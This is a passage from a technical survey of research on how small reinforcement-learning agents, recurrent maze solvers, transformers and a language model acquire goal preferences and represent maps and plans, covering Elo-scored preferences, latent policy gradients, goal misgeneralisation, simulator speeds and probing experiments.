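The goal objects combine three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), which makes 12 objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one on each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 two-stage agents. They left out blue goals in the second stage because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the image, so blue should behave much like red. Another 190 agents, whose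 training included worthless distractor objects, bring the total to 298.

Each test maze contains two objects. Adding the colour green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, brings the set to 24 objects, which make 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, for about 8.2 million episodes across all agents.

### Turning choices into scores

Brown and Young summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that rates chess players by their wins and losses. Here the objects are the players, and an object "wins" when the agent reaches it first. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the probability that A wins is

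P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

Suppose an agent in mazes with a red cross and a blue ring reaches the cross 60 times, the ring 20 times and neither 20 times. Leaving out one outcome at a time gives three comparisons: the cross beats the ring in 60 of 80 cases, the cross beats "neither" in 60 of 80, and the ring ties with "neither". A 75 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points. Brown and Young set the score of "neither" to 0, so the ring also scores 0 and the cross scores about 191.

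Now suppose the ring beats a black diamond 75 per cent of the time, which puts the diamond at −191. The cross then leads the diamond by 382 points, and the formula predicts that it will beat the diamond 90 per cent of the time, although the agent has never faced that pair. If the agent preferred the diamond to the cross, its preferences would be circular and no set of scores could fit them.

For each agent, Brown and Young fitted scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. So 24 scores describe most of an agent's 276 choices, even though the reward in training never depended on a choice between two unfamiliar objects.

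The result shows that the preferences are roughly consistent, but it doesn't show what they consist of. An agent that headed for whatever most strongly activated its early layers would also have a consistent ranking. The colour-versus-shape study in Procgen had already shown that an apparent preference can depend on which colour channel an agent relies on.

### What training history does to preferences

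Brown and Young measured how much an agent favoured a feature, such as red, by averaging the agent's scores over all objects with that feature. Shape generally mattered more than colour. For example, the agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, although the agent trained on a red diamond went mainly for red objects. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls are also black.

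Agents kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. To check that this effect was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in one feature of the first goal. A feature scored much higher in agents whose first goal had included it.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's old preference interfered with learning a new one. Training on a red diamond and then a red cross strengthened the agent's preference for red, but left it with a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on the red cross alone. In some runs, the learning curves show that reward hardly fell when the goal changed, which suggests that the agent was already pursuing red and had little to gain from learning about crosses. Psychologists call a similar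 effect in animal conditioning "blocking".

The order of the stages therefore matters when the goals share a feature. Agents often valued crosses much less when the cross came second. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common. Each example comes from one agent with one random seed, so the averages over many training histories are better evidence.

### Latent policy gradients

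Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million weights with ten latent variables, w, and simulates how training would change them.

The model represents each object as a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each of the four colours and six shapes, and gives it a value v = φ·Sw. The saliency matrix S controls how quickly the agent learns about each feature and how much learning about one feature affects another. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). With two objects, the probabilities of reaching a, b and neither are in the ratio e^(v_a) : e^(v_b) : 1.

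For each stage of training, the simulation adjusts w in 100 small steps to increase

J = p + τ·h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second term is largest at p = ½ and keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. Without a distractor, the slope of J with respect to w is (1 − τv)·p(1 − p)·Sᵀφ, so learning stops once v reaches 1/τ. With the fitted τ of 0.698, this happens at v = 1.43, where the agent has an 81 per cent chance of reaching the goal. The next stage starts from the final values of w in the previous stage.

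A simplified version shows how this produces the effects above. Suppose every feature is learned equally fast and independently (S is the identity matrix), all values start at zero, and learning stops at v = 1.4. Each stage then adds whatever value its goal still lacks, split equally between the goal's two features.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
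| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the second row, the red cross is already worth 0.7 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Only 0.7 is left to learn, so the cross shape gains 0.35 instead of 0.70. The second stage doesn't change the diamond's value. Swapping the stages swaps the values of diamond and cross. In the last row, the goals share no features, so the order makes no difference.

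The fitted saliency matrix also captures the differences between features. In it, about two-thirds of the gain from training on a red cross goes to the cross shape and a third to red. When the training object is a red diamond, 56 per cent of the gain goes to red, which matches the exception to the rule about shape.

All the agents share the model's 57 adjustable numbers: the 55 free entries of S, plus τ and a common starting value for w. Brown and Young measured the model's errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly.

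| Agents used for fitting | Agents predicted | Error | Error if all outcomes are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | The same agents | 0.151 | 0.368 |
| Three-quarters of training histories | The other quarter | 0.153 | 0.368 |
| One-stage | Two-stage | 0.185 | 0.378 |
| Trained without distractors | Trained with distractors | 0.154 | 0.366 |

The third row is the hardest test because the model has to predict the effect of a second stage without any examples of one. Its error is still half that of uniform guessing. A model that adds separate values for colour and shape can reach an error of 0.125 at best, even when those values are fitted directly to each agent. Giving each object its own value lowers this limit to 0.092, so some preferences must depend on particular combinations of colour and shape.

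Training history matters. A version of the model that considered only the last stage had an error of 0.204 across all agents, compared with 0.151 for the full model. The order of the stages matters less than the examples might suggest, since a version that treated both stages as simultaneous had an error of 0.153. The gap between that version and the full model was wider when they had to predict two-stage agents from one-stage ones (0.202 against 0.185 for the full model).

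### Goals that come apart, and goals that don't

The study depends on goals whose features vary independently. Each colour appears with every shape, so researchers can change one feature of a training goal while keeping the other, which leaves few possible causes for any difference in the trained agents' preferences. In one task in *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), the goal is a red ball and the distractor is a green key, so if the agent succeeds, researchers can't tell from its success whether it is looking for something red or for a ball.

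DistShift, from the widely used MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds, leaves even more explanations open. In training, the goal is always in the top-right corner and the lava is always in the same place, so an agent that succeeds may be looking for the goal, heading for the corner, following a wall or repeating a memorised series of moves. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) identified which by training a decision tree, a series of if–then tests, instead of a neural network. A researcher can read this policy directly because it is a short list of tests. Marton (2026) covers such trees at length in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*.

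The tree had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. It had no rule for finding the goal. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck, and so did neural networks trained on the same level. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, but Langosco and colleagues would count getting stuck as a loss of competence. After retraining with random positions, the tree recognised the goal and walked into it.

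Random placement works only if it produces enough levels on which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied an alternative in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. If an agent ignores the true goal, the adversary will find levels that expose this. They proved that a policy within ε of minimising this worst-case shortfall is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, existing versions of the method reduced goal misgeneralisation but didn't always prevent it.

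### The cost of another seed

Training all 298 agents took at most 1.46 billion steps in total, even if none of the 190 agents trained with distractors reused an earlier stage. That is fewer steps than a single Sokoban run by Taufeeque and colleagues, which lets Brown and Young treat each agent as one data point.

They trained on images with a standard software package, but newer simulators can run far faster. Many of these use JAX, a library that compiles Python code to run on graphics processors. The processor runs thousands of copies of the environment at once and trains the network on the same chip, which avoids slow data transfers between processors. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) uses JAX to run grid worlds with changeable rules. *NAVIX* (Pignatelli, Lange and colleagues, 2024) is a rewrite of MiniGrid itself, and *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues,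 2024) is a larger survival game. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) includes a fast version of Pong.

| Environment | Processor | Steps per second, including training |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, original version | Ordinary processor for the game | 3,145 |
| Procgen | RTX 4090 | 7,638 |
| Craftax | RTX 4090 | 266,961 |
| Craftax-Classic, a simpler version | RTX 4090 | 405,618 |
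| XLand-MiniGrid, 9×9 grid | A100 | About 1 million |
| Pong in JAX | RTX 5090 | 35.5 million |
| NAVIX, empty grid, 2,048 agents at once | A100 | About 42 million |

The networks and processors differ, so the table gives orders of magnitude, not a ranking. For NAVIX, Pignatelli and colleagues report about 670 million steps a second, but 2,048 agents taking 1 million steps each in 49 seconds comes to 42 million a second. Their figure is 16 times larger, and each agent trained on 16 copies of the grid, so they probably counted every step 16 times.

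Headline simulation speeds often exclude training. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 42.8 million frames a second for a strategy game with randomly moving players on one H200 processor. The JAX version of Pong runs at 275 million steps a second with random moves, but at only 35.5 million when training a network of about 2 million weights. Larger grids also slow XLand-MiniGrid considerably.

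At 1 million steps a second, one of Brown and Young's training stages would take three seconds, and training all 298 agents would take about 24 minutes, or about four hours with ten seeds each. Training on images would be slower. Matthews and colleagues found that Craftax ran about ten times faster when the agent received symbols instead of pixels. Even at a tenth of the speed, ten seeds per agent would take about 40 hours, roughly as long as one seed per agent would take at 10,000 steps a second. Testing would add to these times, since 27,600 episodes of up to 200 steps can total 5.5 million steps per agent, more than a training stage.

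Researchers could then measure how often a training history produces a given preference, instead of reporting a single result. Pignatelli and colleagues already ran their standard comparisons with 32 seeds, and Matthews and colleagues ran ten seeds of a billion steps each. More seeds don't remove every source of chance, though. In XLand-MiniGrid, a separate number determines the walls and starting positions, so researchers can vary the maps and the training seeds independently. They need to vary both to know which one a result depends on.

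### Behaviour without a mechanism

Brown and Young did not examine the inside of any network. Their latent variables summarise behaviour, and nobody has shown that the networks contain anything corresponding to them. An agent with a low score for black objects may have no preference for them or may fail to detect them against black walls, and only examining its activations could distinguish these explanations. The preference for shape may also be specific to convolutional networks, since the study used only one architecture.

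The mazes are no better suited to studying plans. Computing ground-truth plans takes almost no compute, but the study recorded only which object the agent reached. About a fifth of the squares are blocked at random, so most detours are short and a wrong turn adds few steps. A designer could add walls to lengthen the detours, but the feedforward network would still do the same amount of computation for every move.

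## Mazes and trees as supervised tasks: networks that can repeat their computation

A network with a fixed number of layers, like Brown and Young's, can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps in a single pass. If solving a task by look-ahead takes more steps than that, the network must find a shortcut or fail. Researchers therefore have to choose the environment and the architecture together.

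Much of the evidence on this limit comes from supervised learning, in which researchers train a network on problems paired with correct answers instead of rewarding it for its actions. The problems are mostly mazes and small trees, and the answers are the routes through them.

### How many layers a route needs

A 3×3 convolution computes each new value from a square and its eight neighbours, so after L layers, a value can depend only on squares up to L rows and L columns away. Opposite corners of a 59×59 maze are 58 rows and 58 columns apart, so a network with fewer than 58 such layers can't use what is at one corner to compute its output at the other, however researchers train it.

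Following a winding corridor takes more layers than crossing the maze in a straight line. Suppose a network runs breadth-first search from the goal, with each layer marking the squares one move further out. On a route of 48 moves, the marks reach the start after 48 layers. A 20-layer network would leave the start unmarked, so nothing there would show which way to go. In mazes whose corridors run along alternate rows and columns, the longest possible route winds back and forth through every open row, and its length grows with the area of the maze.

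| Maze | Layers to cross it from corner to corner | Layers to follow the longest possible route |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 8 | 48 |
| 13×13 | 12 | 96 |
| 59×59 | 58 | 1,798 |
| 201×201 | 200 | 20,400 |

The right-hand column applies only to this method. Dead-end filling instead repeatedly blocks every open square that has just one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the route. The number of rounds equals the length of the longest dead-end branch, so a 48-move route with side branches of at most five squares takes five rounds. The number of sequential steps a network needs therefore depends on the algorithm it has learned as well as the length of the solution.

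### Training on small mazes, testing on large ones

*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) introduced the standard version of the task, with 60,000 mazes in each of the sizes 9×9, 11×11 and 13×13. The network receives an image of the maze with the start and goal in colour, and labels each pixel as on or off the shortest route. An answer counts as correct only if every pixel is labelled correctly.

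In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 9×9 mazes and tested them on 13×13 ones. Their recurrent networks repeat one block of four layers, with one layer before the block and three after it, so k iterations give an effective depth of 4k + 4 layers. They compared these with feedforward networks of the same depth in which each block had its own weights. At 20 layers, the recurrent networks solved 12.7 per cent of the larger mazes and the feedforward ones 7.9 per cent. At 44 layers, the figures were 29.7 and 22.5 per cent.

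Recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations, or 84 layers, solved about half of the larger mazes. With five more iterations at test time and no further training, they solved over 70 per cent.

The larger mazes were difficult partly because information had to travel further across them. When Schwarzschild and colleagues spread each filter's nine entries further apart, each layer carried information further, and 20-layer recurrent networks solved 33.6 per cent of the larger mazes, up from 12.7 per cent. The feedforward networks also improved, but by less.

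These networks could also lose a solution after finding it. In one example, the output was correct for two iterations before a few pixels flipped. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this problem "overthinking" and made two changes to prevent it. The first, recall, gives the block the original maze x at every iteration, so that its activations φ follow

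φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁, x),

where r is the repeated block. The second is a training method. They run the network for a random number of iterations, treat the result as a new starting point, and train the network to reach the solution from there within another random number of iterations. The network then can't rely on knowing which iteration it is on.

Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 9×9 mazes with at most 30 iterations. Their best networks solved 97 per cent of 59×59 mazes on average. Networks trained without the new method solved 83 per cent, and those without recall failed completely. On 100 mazes of 201×201 squares, the network solved 74, and in 20 of the remaining 26 it got only one pixel wrong out of 166,464. It also solved an 801×801 maze using 20,000 iterations, equivalent to 100,004 layers. Each network took up to eight hours to train on one GPU.

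They also intervened in the computation. After 50 iterations on one maze, they replaced the network's activations with those from a different maze. A network with recall went back to solving the maze in its input. It also recovered when they set all its activations to zero, and when they moved the goal two steps closer to the start, it corrected the route within a few iterations. So the network keeps changing its activations until they fit the input maze, rather than just preserving an answer it has already found.

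### Changes that more iterations don't fix

Mazes can differ from the training mazes in ways other than size. The original mazes had no loops, and the start was always a dead end, with exactly one open neighbour. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) varied both properties in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. They tested Bansal's network and an equilibrium network, whose output comes from a state that another iteration would leave unchanged.

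| Change to the test mazes | Bansal's network | Equilibrium network |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, up to 99×99 | Solved every maze, given 3,000 iterations | Less accurate above 59×59 |
| 9×9, start with more than one open neighbour allowed | Accuracy fell from 100 to 72 per cent | Accuracy fell from 100 to 94 per cent |
| Some walls removed, creating loops | Accuracy fell rapidly | Accuracy fell almost identically |

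More iterations didn't fix the failures caused by the start or by loops. So a network that solves a maze a hundred times larger than any it trained on can fail on a small one because of a detail a human solver would hardly notice.

The failures on loops suggest that Bansal's network had learned something close to dead-end filling. Every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so dead-end filling never removes it, and the network's output kept the loops too. Knutson and colleagues compared the network with dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The two outputs were identical, including mistakes, in 98.8 per cent of cases. But this match holds only for mazes that start at a dead end. When the start has several neighbours, dead-end filling still works but the network often fails, so it has not learned the exact algorithm.

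Knutson and colleagues suggest that this is a case of goal misgeneralisation, and the comparison is partly useful. "Mark the shortest route" and "mark whatever isn't a dead end" give the same answers throughout training, and a maze with a loop separates them, just as moving the coin does in CoinRun. But the network takes no actions and receives no reward, so the test distinguishes between two algorithms rather than two goals.

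More varied training helped only partly. When the researchers trained new networks on 9×9 mazes in which each wall had a 1 per cent chance of being removed, overall accuracy rose sharply. But as they added more loops, the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer match the networks' behaviour to any known algorithm.

The networks could also give the right answer without their activations settling. On 59×59 mazes, Bansal's network ended up alternating between two states in 98 of 100 cases. The equilibrium network always settled, but it was less accurate on large mazes. Anyone following a decoded plan over time therefore shouldn't assume that a network is unfinished just because its activations are still changing.

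### A transformer that runs out of layers

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, process a sequence of tokens, which here stand for places in a tree or maze. Their attention heads let each position copy information from any earlier position in a single layer, however far back it is. But when each look-up depends on the result of the previous one, every look-up needs its own layer.

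*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) explains how one such network finds paths. Each problem is a random binary tree with 16 nodes, given as a shuffled list of connections from parent to child, followed by a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node without children. The network must list the nodes from root to goal, one at a time. At every fork, it must determine which child leads to the goal before writing any node beyond that fork. The network has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the complete correct path for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new ones.

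The network works backwards from the goal. Suppose the path is A → B → C → D → G, and the network is at A:

1. The first layer stores each parent's name alongside its child's and copies G to the position where the next answer will appear.
2. The second layer looks up G and finds its parent, D.
3. The third layer looks up D and finds C.
4. The fourth layer looks up C and finds B, which is the next node to output.

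A network with L layers can climb L − 1 levels in this way, so this one can climb five. To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of one layer's head with its output on a different tree that shared the node the head should have found. If the account is right, the swap should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept close to 100 per cent of its performance. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the researchers predicted which changes to the activations would make no difference.

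For longer paths, the network runs the same procedure from several other nodes at once and stores the partial paths at positions it no longer needs, such as those of commas. If the main position holds B → C → G and another holds A → E → B, a later layer can join them at B. A probe recovered these partial paths with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8 per cent. Replacing the stored partial paths had no effect on the predictions up to four steps and little at five, but it had a considerable effect beyond that.

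The network also has a fallback in its last two layers, which find the children of the current node and make those that are leaves less probable, since a leaf other than the goal is a dead end. This rule looks just one step ahead, but long paths in these trees have fewer forks, so it often picks the correct node. A high score on deep problems could therefore come partly from a shallow rule. Brinkmann and colleagues could tell the mechanisms apart because they knew the exact depth of every problem. Their detailed analysis covers only lists that run from the leaves up to the root.

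The chain from the goal to the current node is a plan, because the network represents these future steps before taking them and they affect its next step. The chain isn't evidence of search, since each node in a tree has only one parent and a network climbing from the goal never has to choose between alternatives.

A transformer can also get around its depth limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a one-layer transformer that finds the path from goal to root by writing out one node at a time. Finding the path from root to goal takes two stages, first writing the path backwards and then forwards. The network runs again for each node it writes, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of the path.

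### Maps inside maze-solving transformers

Mazes written as lists of connections give transformers a similar task. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on the activations at only the last token before the network begins its route. After an early layer, the probes could reconstruct nearly all the walls of the maze. In a smaller network, one attention head consistently attended to squares connected to the current one.

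The routes were less orderly. On new 6×6 mazes without loops, the better network reached the target 99.2 per cent of the time but took the shortest route only 82.4 per cent of the time. A smaller network, trained only on mazes without forks, reached the target in 94.5 per cent of these mazes, but only 37.5 per cent of its routes respected the walls. It had evidently learned that a route should end at the target better than it had learned how to get there, which a score based only on arrival would not have shown.

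The probes showed that the map was present but didn't show whether the network used it. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested whether two networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, used their maps. They trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. In Terry, each connection between two squares had its own feature. Switching on the feature for a connection that didn't exist could make Terry route its path through the wall. Switching features on worked better than switching them off.

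Stan used two features for each connection, one specific to it and one shared by all. Spies and colleagues think earlier attempts to edit such networks along a probe's direction failed because the edits also changed the shared feature. Adding a connection to Stan's map still worked in 35 per cent of cases. Removing one never worked, because it required input lists longer than Stan could handle.

These edits change where the network's map allows it to go, much as the cheese edits in Procgen changed where the cheese appeared to be. They don't show whether the network has worked out the whole route before its first move. Testing that would require decoding later moves before the first one is made, then changing them without changing the map.

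### Repeated transformers

More recent puzzle solvers combine attention with repetition. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million weights and two modules, one of which updates its activations more often than the other. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified it to the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network. TRM keeps a current answer y and working activations z. It updates z six times and then y once, does this three times per round, and runs for up to 16 rounds. Each update passes through both layers, so a round has 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers and a full run has up to 672, compared with an effective depth of 384 for HRM.

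Both networks trained on just 1,000 mazes of 30×30 squares, along with rotated and reflected copies. The shortest route through each maze was longer than 110 steps. TRM solved 85.3 per cent of the test mazes and HRM 74.5 per cent, while a 27-million-weight network that predicted the answer directly solved none. Repetition alone wasn't enough, since a version of TRM without attention solved no mazes, although it solved 87.4 per cent of very hard Sudoku puzzles. Training on the mazes took up to 24 hours on four GPUs, several times the compute used for Bansal's networks.

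Researchers disagree about what the repetition does. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that HRM's average error on Sudoku falls smoothly from round to round. On individual puzzles, however, either the error stays flat for many rounds and then suddenly drops to zero, or the network settles on a wrong answer. HRM sometimes failed on puzzles with only one empty cell, apparently because it had trained only on hard ones. Ren and Liu conclude that the network is guessing repeatedly rather than refining an answer. By giving it more chances to guess and more varied training, they raised its accuracy from 55.0 to 96.9 per cent.

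*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) describes the same network as refining its solution step by step. Much of the paper's evidence is averages over many puzzles, which would look gradual even if each puzzle were solved in a single jump, so that evidence doesn't refute Ren and Liu. Experiments on thinking time should therefore include plots of individual levels as well as the average.

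Mazes may show little refinement, even when the route is long. Rodrigues and Kang found that HRM's route largely settles after the first update. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that the network's activations change most sharply at the first step, and that this pattern is clearer on mazes than on Sudoku. One round of HRM has 24 layers and the route has 110 or more steps, so the network can't be tracing most of the route at one square per layer.

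Rodrigues and Kang also tested whether HRM uses the information that probes can read from its activations. A probe could tell with 95.7 per cent accuracy whether the network's route was valid, but deleting the probe's direction from the activations did no more damage than deleting a random one. Another probe predicted with 77.5 per cent accuracy whether the network had solved the maze exactly, but HRM solves about 75 per cent of these mazes, so always predicting success would be almost as accurate. From the fourth step onward, the larger intervention of replacing the faster module's activations with those from another maze reduced the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points. The activations evidently contain information that HRM uses, but not in the directions that the probes found.

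*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites a finding that the share of hard Sudokus TRM solves keeps rising as it runs far beyond its training limit. Researchers can therefore use Sudoku to see the effect of varying computing time, whereas on HRM's mazes most of the change happens in the first update.

### Right answers instead of rewards

These tasks are among the best for studying how a network computes a route. Breadth-first search gives exact answers for mazes, and a tree has only one path from root to goal. A maze with loops can have several shortest routes, and a fair score must accept them all. A single setting controls the difficulty of each task, maze size for mazes and the distance from root to goal for trees. In trees, that distance is also the number of levels a network must climb. Maze size is a rougher control because it lengthens both the routes and the dead ends, and a network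 may need to follow only one of these. A convolutional maze solver trains in about eight GPU-hours, a fifth of what Langosco and colleagues' maze agents needed.

The drawback is that researchers teach these networks the correct route. In the image-based mazes, the route is the output, so decoding it from the later activations mostly recovers an answer that the network was trained to give. It doesn't show that a network would learn to plan if planning were merely useful for earning reward. The transformers that write one step at a time also learn from complete correct routes, but they are a better test because a plan for later steps can exist before the network writes them.

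These tasks also have no goal to discover, because every input marks the target and training penalises any other answer. The network never has to choose between two objects, and a wrong turn only produces a wrong label. To study whether an agent learns to plan and which goal it learns, while still controlling computing time, researchers need a network that can repeat its computation and is trained by reward, like the ones that play Sokoban.

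## Text grid worlds and foraging worlds: full against partial observation

A language model can take longer over a move by writing out its reasoning first. Researchers can also state its goal in the prompt, whereas the agents in earlier sections had to learn theirs by training on the maze. Arghal and colleagues used small grids to test how consistently a model pursues a stated goal, and showed it the whole grid at every step. In the survival game ForageWorld, by contrast, agents see about 1 per cent of the map at a time.

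### A grid the model sees whole

Arghal and colleagues chose the language model GPT-OSS-20B because OpenAI has published its weights, which let them record its activations. They wrote each grid as rows of symbols for walls, open squares, the agent and the goal, with one token per square. The model reads the current grid, writes some reasoning and names one move.

The grids measured 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares a side, with six wall densities from 0 (an open room) to 1 (a maze without loops). Ten random grids for each combination of size and density made 300 in total, and the model played each one ten times. A run ended after 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route. A* search supplied the optimal moves.

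The share of moves that were optimal fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent in open rooms to 66.6 per cent in mazes. A greedy rule would also score 100 per cent in open rooms. The maze score is below the level an agent needs to reach the goal within the limit. Each move by an agent that never walks into a wall takes it one step closer to the goal or one step further away, so it must choose correctly at least five times in six to arrive in time.

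### Turning the grid around

A model might do well only on certain layouts, such as those with the goal above the start. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped its rows with its columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. These changes preserve the grid's size, wall density and shortest route length, so the task stays equally difficult. Across 300 pairs of original and altered grids, they found no significant difference in success or accuracy (p-values from 0.18 to 0.95).

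They conclude that the model responds to the task's structure rather than to incidental features of the layout. But the test could easily miss a directional bias. Suppose the model does better when the goal is above it. Flipping the grids upside down then makes some harder and others easier. If the generator places goals above and below the start equally often, these changes average to zero. A more sensitive test would measure how much each grid's result changes in either direction, and compare that with the variation between repeated runs on the same grid.

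Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026) tested nine language models on partly hidden text grids in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* and found a general bias towards moving up and right. The bias was strongest in the worst-performing models, some of which got stuck in the upper-right corner.

### A key without a door

Arghal and colleagues also added a key to the grid. When a locked door blocks the route, a model that seeks keys for their own sake behaves like one that fetches the key only to reach the goal. Without the door, the two models can behave differently. In a third variant, two routes are equally short and a useless key lies on one of them.

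| Variant | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed to open a door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two shortest routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | Not applicable |

With no door, the model still nearly always reached the goal, so the key distracted it but did not replace the goal. Only about 3 per cent of its moves were non-optimal. Of these, 75 per cent headed toward the key, compared with about half for random moves, but this figure is based on few moves.

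In the third variant, the model took the route with the key about two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues don't report how often it took the same route when the key was absent, so a preference for one side of the grid could explain part of this. The success rates in the last two rows differ by about four percentage points, which is well within what chance could produce.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The association may also come from the prompt, which explains how keys and doors work and stresses that the agent must fetch the key before opening a door. Removing that passage when there is no door would help distinguish these explanations. Retraining would test the first more directly, but nobody can train hundreds of such models with different histories, the way Brown and Young trained their maze agents.

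### What the probes recovered

Arghal and colleagues recorded activations in three layers just before and just after the written reasoning to find out what the model represents. Their map probe takes these activations and the coordinates of one square, and labels the square as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid. A separate decoder predicts the next ten moves.

| Decoded from the activations | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
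|---|---|---|
| Squares labelled correctly | 75% | 60% |
| Goal squares labelled as the goal | 83% | 56% |
| Agent squares labelled as the agent | 85% | 55% |
| Next move correct | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Next five moves all correct | 7.3% | Lower |

Arghal and colleagues infer that reasoning shifts what the model's activations encode, from a broad map and longer plans toward the next move. The pattern is consistent with this inference, but each reading has weaknesses.

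The map in the table comes from a small nonlinear network. It labelled 69 to 75 per cent of squares correctly, depending on the grid size, while linear probes managed only 20 to 39 per cent. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly, but their linear probe could hardly have succeeded. For a square at (x, y), its score for each label is

a·h + bx + cy + d,

where h is the activations and the other letters are fixed weights. The term a·h is the same for every square, so a change in the activations can't move the highest "goal" score from one square to another. The probe would therefore fail to locate the goal even if the model stored its row and column in a simple linear form. Training a separate linear probe for each square would avoid this problem.

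The decoded maps are also blurred. On 15×15 grids, the probe correctly labelled 87 per cent of the goal squares, but only 7 per cent of the squares it labelled as the goal were correct, so it marked about 12 squares per grid. Part of the blur may come from the probe's training. The researchers repeated examples of the rarer labels until all labels were equally common, which tends to make a probe use "goal" too often. When they took only the square the probe rated most likely to be the goal, it was exactly right in 80 per cent of the smallest grids and 20 per cent of the largest, although it missed by fewer than two squares on average.

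They then tested whether the model's mistakes would have been correct on its decoded map. About 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the decoded one, which they take as evidence that the model was pursuing the goal with a faulty map. Some of these moves would be optimal on the decoded map by chance, because two of the four directions are often optimal. Overall, on 7×7 grids, the model's moves matched the true grid 97.3 per cent of the time and the decoded map 90.1 per cent of the time. If the model were using the decoded map, its moves should have matched that map at least as well as the true grid.

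For plans, the decoder had to predict all ten moves at once, so it couldn't build a plausible route by extending its own earlier guesses. Arghal and colleagues also varied the decoder's size, reasoning that a decoder solving the grid itself should improve as it grew. The two-layer version did best overall, ahead of the four-layer one. This is useful evidence that the decoder wasn't solving the grid itself, but with only 3,000 training runs, the larger decoder may have overfitted.

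The baseline for five correct moves is random guessing, which succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time. Real routes are far more regular than random moves. If a fifth of them began with five moves in the same direction, picking one direction at random and repeating it would be right 5 per cent of the time. A decoder trained only on the positions of the agent and the goal would be a better baseline for the 7.3 per cent. The 66.5 per cent after reasoning is also less impressive than it seems, because by then the model is almost certain of its next move, and a complete reading of its activations should recover that move nearly every time.

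### From correlation to cause

Arghal and colleagues followed up with activation patching. They paired 7×7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and shared no optimal first move, then copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Patching all the layers at once changed it, but only at the tokens that spell out the grid or at the last token before the answer. In 144 control runs where both grids had the same optimal first move, patching left the model's move unchanged.

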